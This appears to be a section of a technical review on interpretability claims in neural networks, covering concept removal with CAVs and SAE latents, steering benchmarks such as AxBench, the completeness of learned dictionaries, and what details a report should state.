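Changing the input is often a better way to test whether a network relies on a particular concept than listing units. For example, adding and removing watermarks on many otherwise identical pictures would show whether the network's predictions depend on watermarks. If the predictions didn't change, that would be good evidence that the network did not rely on watermarks in those pictures, although other clues could have masked a small effect.

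### "Removing this unit removes X and nothing else"

This is a level 5 claim with an additional condition, so researchers need to measure both the intended effect and the damage to other behaviour. Channel 361 fails the condition because it also helps the network recognise pumas and spider webs. Achtibat and colleagues warn against pruning such channels and suggest correcting only the affected classes.

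Erogullari and colleagues tested directions in a case similar to the watermark. They trained a VGG16 to recognise blond hair, after adding a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and to 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half the pictures with a timestamp and to 10% of those without. To suppress the timestamp shortcut, they subtracted the part of the activations along the timestamp CAV.

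With an ordinary CAV, accuracy improved slightly on pictures with a timestamp but fell significantly on clean pictures. With a CAV trained to be perpendicular to the others, the network performed well on both. The ordinary CAV's heatmap highlighted the box as well as the timestamp, while the perpendicular CAV's heatmap mainly highlighted the timestamp.

A simplified calculation shows how this damage can arise. The ordinary CAV here is proportional to the difference between average activations with and without a timestamp. Boxes are 40 percentage points more common in the pictures with a timestamp. If half of the training pictures showed blond people, 98.8% of those with a timestamp would show blond hair, compared with 37.6% of those without, a difference of 61 points. If the network represents the three concepts along perpendicular directions of equal length, the timestamp CAV is therefore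 proportional to

timestamp + 0.4 × box + 0.61 × blond

In a clean picture with blond at strength 1 and the other two at 0, removing everything along this CAV reduces blond to 0.76 and the timestamp to −0.40. The network has learned to associate timestamps with blond hair, so both changes make the correct answer less likely.

The perpendicular CAV avoids this problem, but the researchers had labels for the timestamp, the box and blond hair. In a real audit, a watermark CAV may include a concept that the penalty cannot remove because nobody has labelled it.

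Marks and colleagues (2025) used SAE latents to remove a similar shortcut from a text classifier, as Shi and colleagues describe. The classifier had to predict a person's profession, but gender predicted the answer perfectly in its training data. The researchers found the latents that affected the classifier most, and a person read their descriptions and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. For some comparisons, the researchers instead selected units with the help of balanced data, in which gender did not predict the profession. The table gives accuracy for the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier did worst:

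| Change | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Latents selected by a person, switched off | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Same number of random latents, switched off | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Latents selected with balanced data, switched off | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Neurons selected with balanced data, set to their averages | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Latents selected by a person, switched off, then classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |

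The random control shows that the improvement depended on which latents were removed. The comparison with neurons is less reliable, because the researchers used a different kind of ablation and may not have found the best neurons. They also did not test a direction fitted to gender, which would have been the closest equivalent of the timestamp CAV. However, Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) in which SAE latents were worse than neurons at separating facts about geography.

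A latent that detects a concept well may still be a poor tool for removing it. Shi and colleagues report tests by Cassano and colleagues (2026), who used SAEs to erase concepts from image generators. A vision-language model found visible defects in 43–61% of the edited images, compared with 1–2% of images from the unmodified generators. For one method, the rate fell from 57% to 16.3% when the researchers used the latents only to locate the concept and then replaced the affected parts of the representation.

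Steering experiments test the opposite intervention, adding a concept. *AxBench* used a language model to rate whether each response contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which ranges from 0 to 2 and is zero if any rating is zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.543 for a method that fine-tunes a single direction, 0.239 for the difference of averages and 0.165 for SAE latents. Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions.

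Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this ranking was unfair to SAEs. When they used labelled examples to select and name the latents, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's reference for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. According to Shi and colleagues, SAE steering still performed worse than prompting. Part of SAEs' earlier weakness therefore came from how researchers had selected and labelled the latents. But the improved procedure also needed supervision, which reduces the practical advantage of SAEs over a fitted direction.

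AxBench measures fluency and how well the output follows instructions, but not whether adding one concept also adds others. A direction for neckties could score highly even if it also added moustaches.

### "These are all the concepts"

This claim combines level 3 for every feature with level 4 for the whole set. A full list of neurons reconstructs the layer exactly, but a single neuron on it, such as channel 361, can represent several concepts. A set of CAVs covers only the concepts that the user chose. Only a learned dictionary is meant to find all the features, and the evidence so far suggests that its list is incomplete.

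The rules of chess give researchers a list of board properties to look for in chess models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024, reviewed by Shi and colleagues) found that single latents in their best SAEs scored 0.48 on average at detecting these properties, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. The SAEs therefore missed or blurred information that the probes found along fitted directions.

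Tests on artificial data also show that good reconstruction does not guarantee a complete list. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. Two designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the directions. A TopK SAE recovered almost all of them in the same setting, so the result depends on the design. When some features were much more common than others, the first two designs found 7–9% of the directions, nearly all among the most frequent. A watermark that appears in one photograph in a thousand could easily be missing from such a dictionary.

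Making the dictionary wider may not remove the remaining error. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the formula

unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

where d is the number of latents. It gives 31% for about 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. If the formula held at any width, about 19% would always remain, but nobody has shown that this is a lower limit for every method.

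The size of the error does not show how much it affects the output. In one experiment on a language model, researchers split each concept's representation into a small part, containing 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they replaced the small part with another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. Shi and colleagues note that nobody appears to have replicated this result, which came from proprietary models.

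Circuits can also depend on what the dictionary leaves out. Marks and colleagues kept the reconstruction errors in their circuits as separate, uninterpreted units. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A circuit that includes the errors may reproduce the model's behaviour very well, but its named latents do not account for all of that behaviour.

### What to state with a result

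Readers can judge which of the five claims a result supports if they know five things about the experiment. For the watermark, they are:

| Detail | Achtibat and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|
| Coordinates | The channels of one convolutional layer, named features.30, in a VGG-16 with batch normalisation |
| Units | The 20 single channels with the most relevance in the area of the watermark |
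| Choice of examples | Images ranked by the channel's relevance, both overall and for particular classes |
| Unexplained part | The other channels and features that still let the network recognise the safe |
| Intervention | Setting the 20 channels to zero one after another, for one picture, and recording the confidence in four classes |

To interpret a CAV, readers need to know which images were used to fit it and which other concepts are more common in those images than in the comparison set. For an SAE or transcoder, they also need to know its width, its sparsity rule, its reconstruction error, and whether the latent reappears with another random seed. If a report claims that an edit affects only one concept, it should include results for other concepts, such as the accuracy on pumas after removing channel 361.

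These details justify saying that, in this photograph of a safe, 20 channels that respond strongly in the area of the watermark contributed to the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. To say that the network relies on watermarks to recognise safes in general, the researchers would need to repeat the intervention on many pictures, with and without watermarks.
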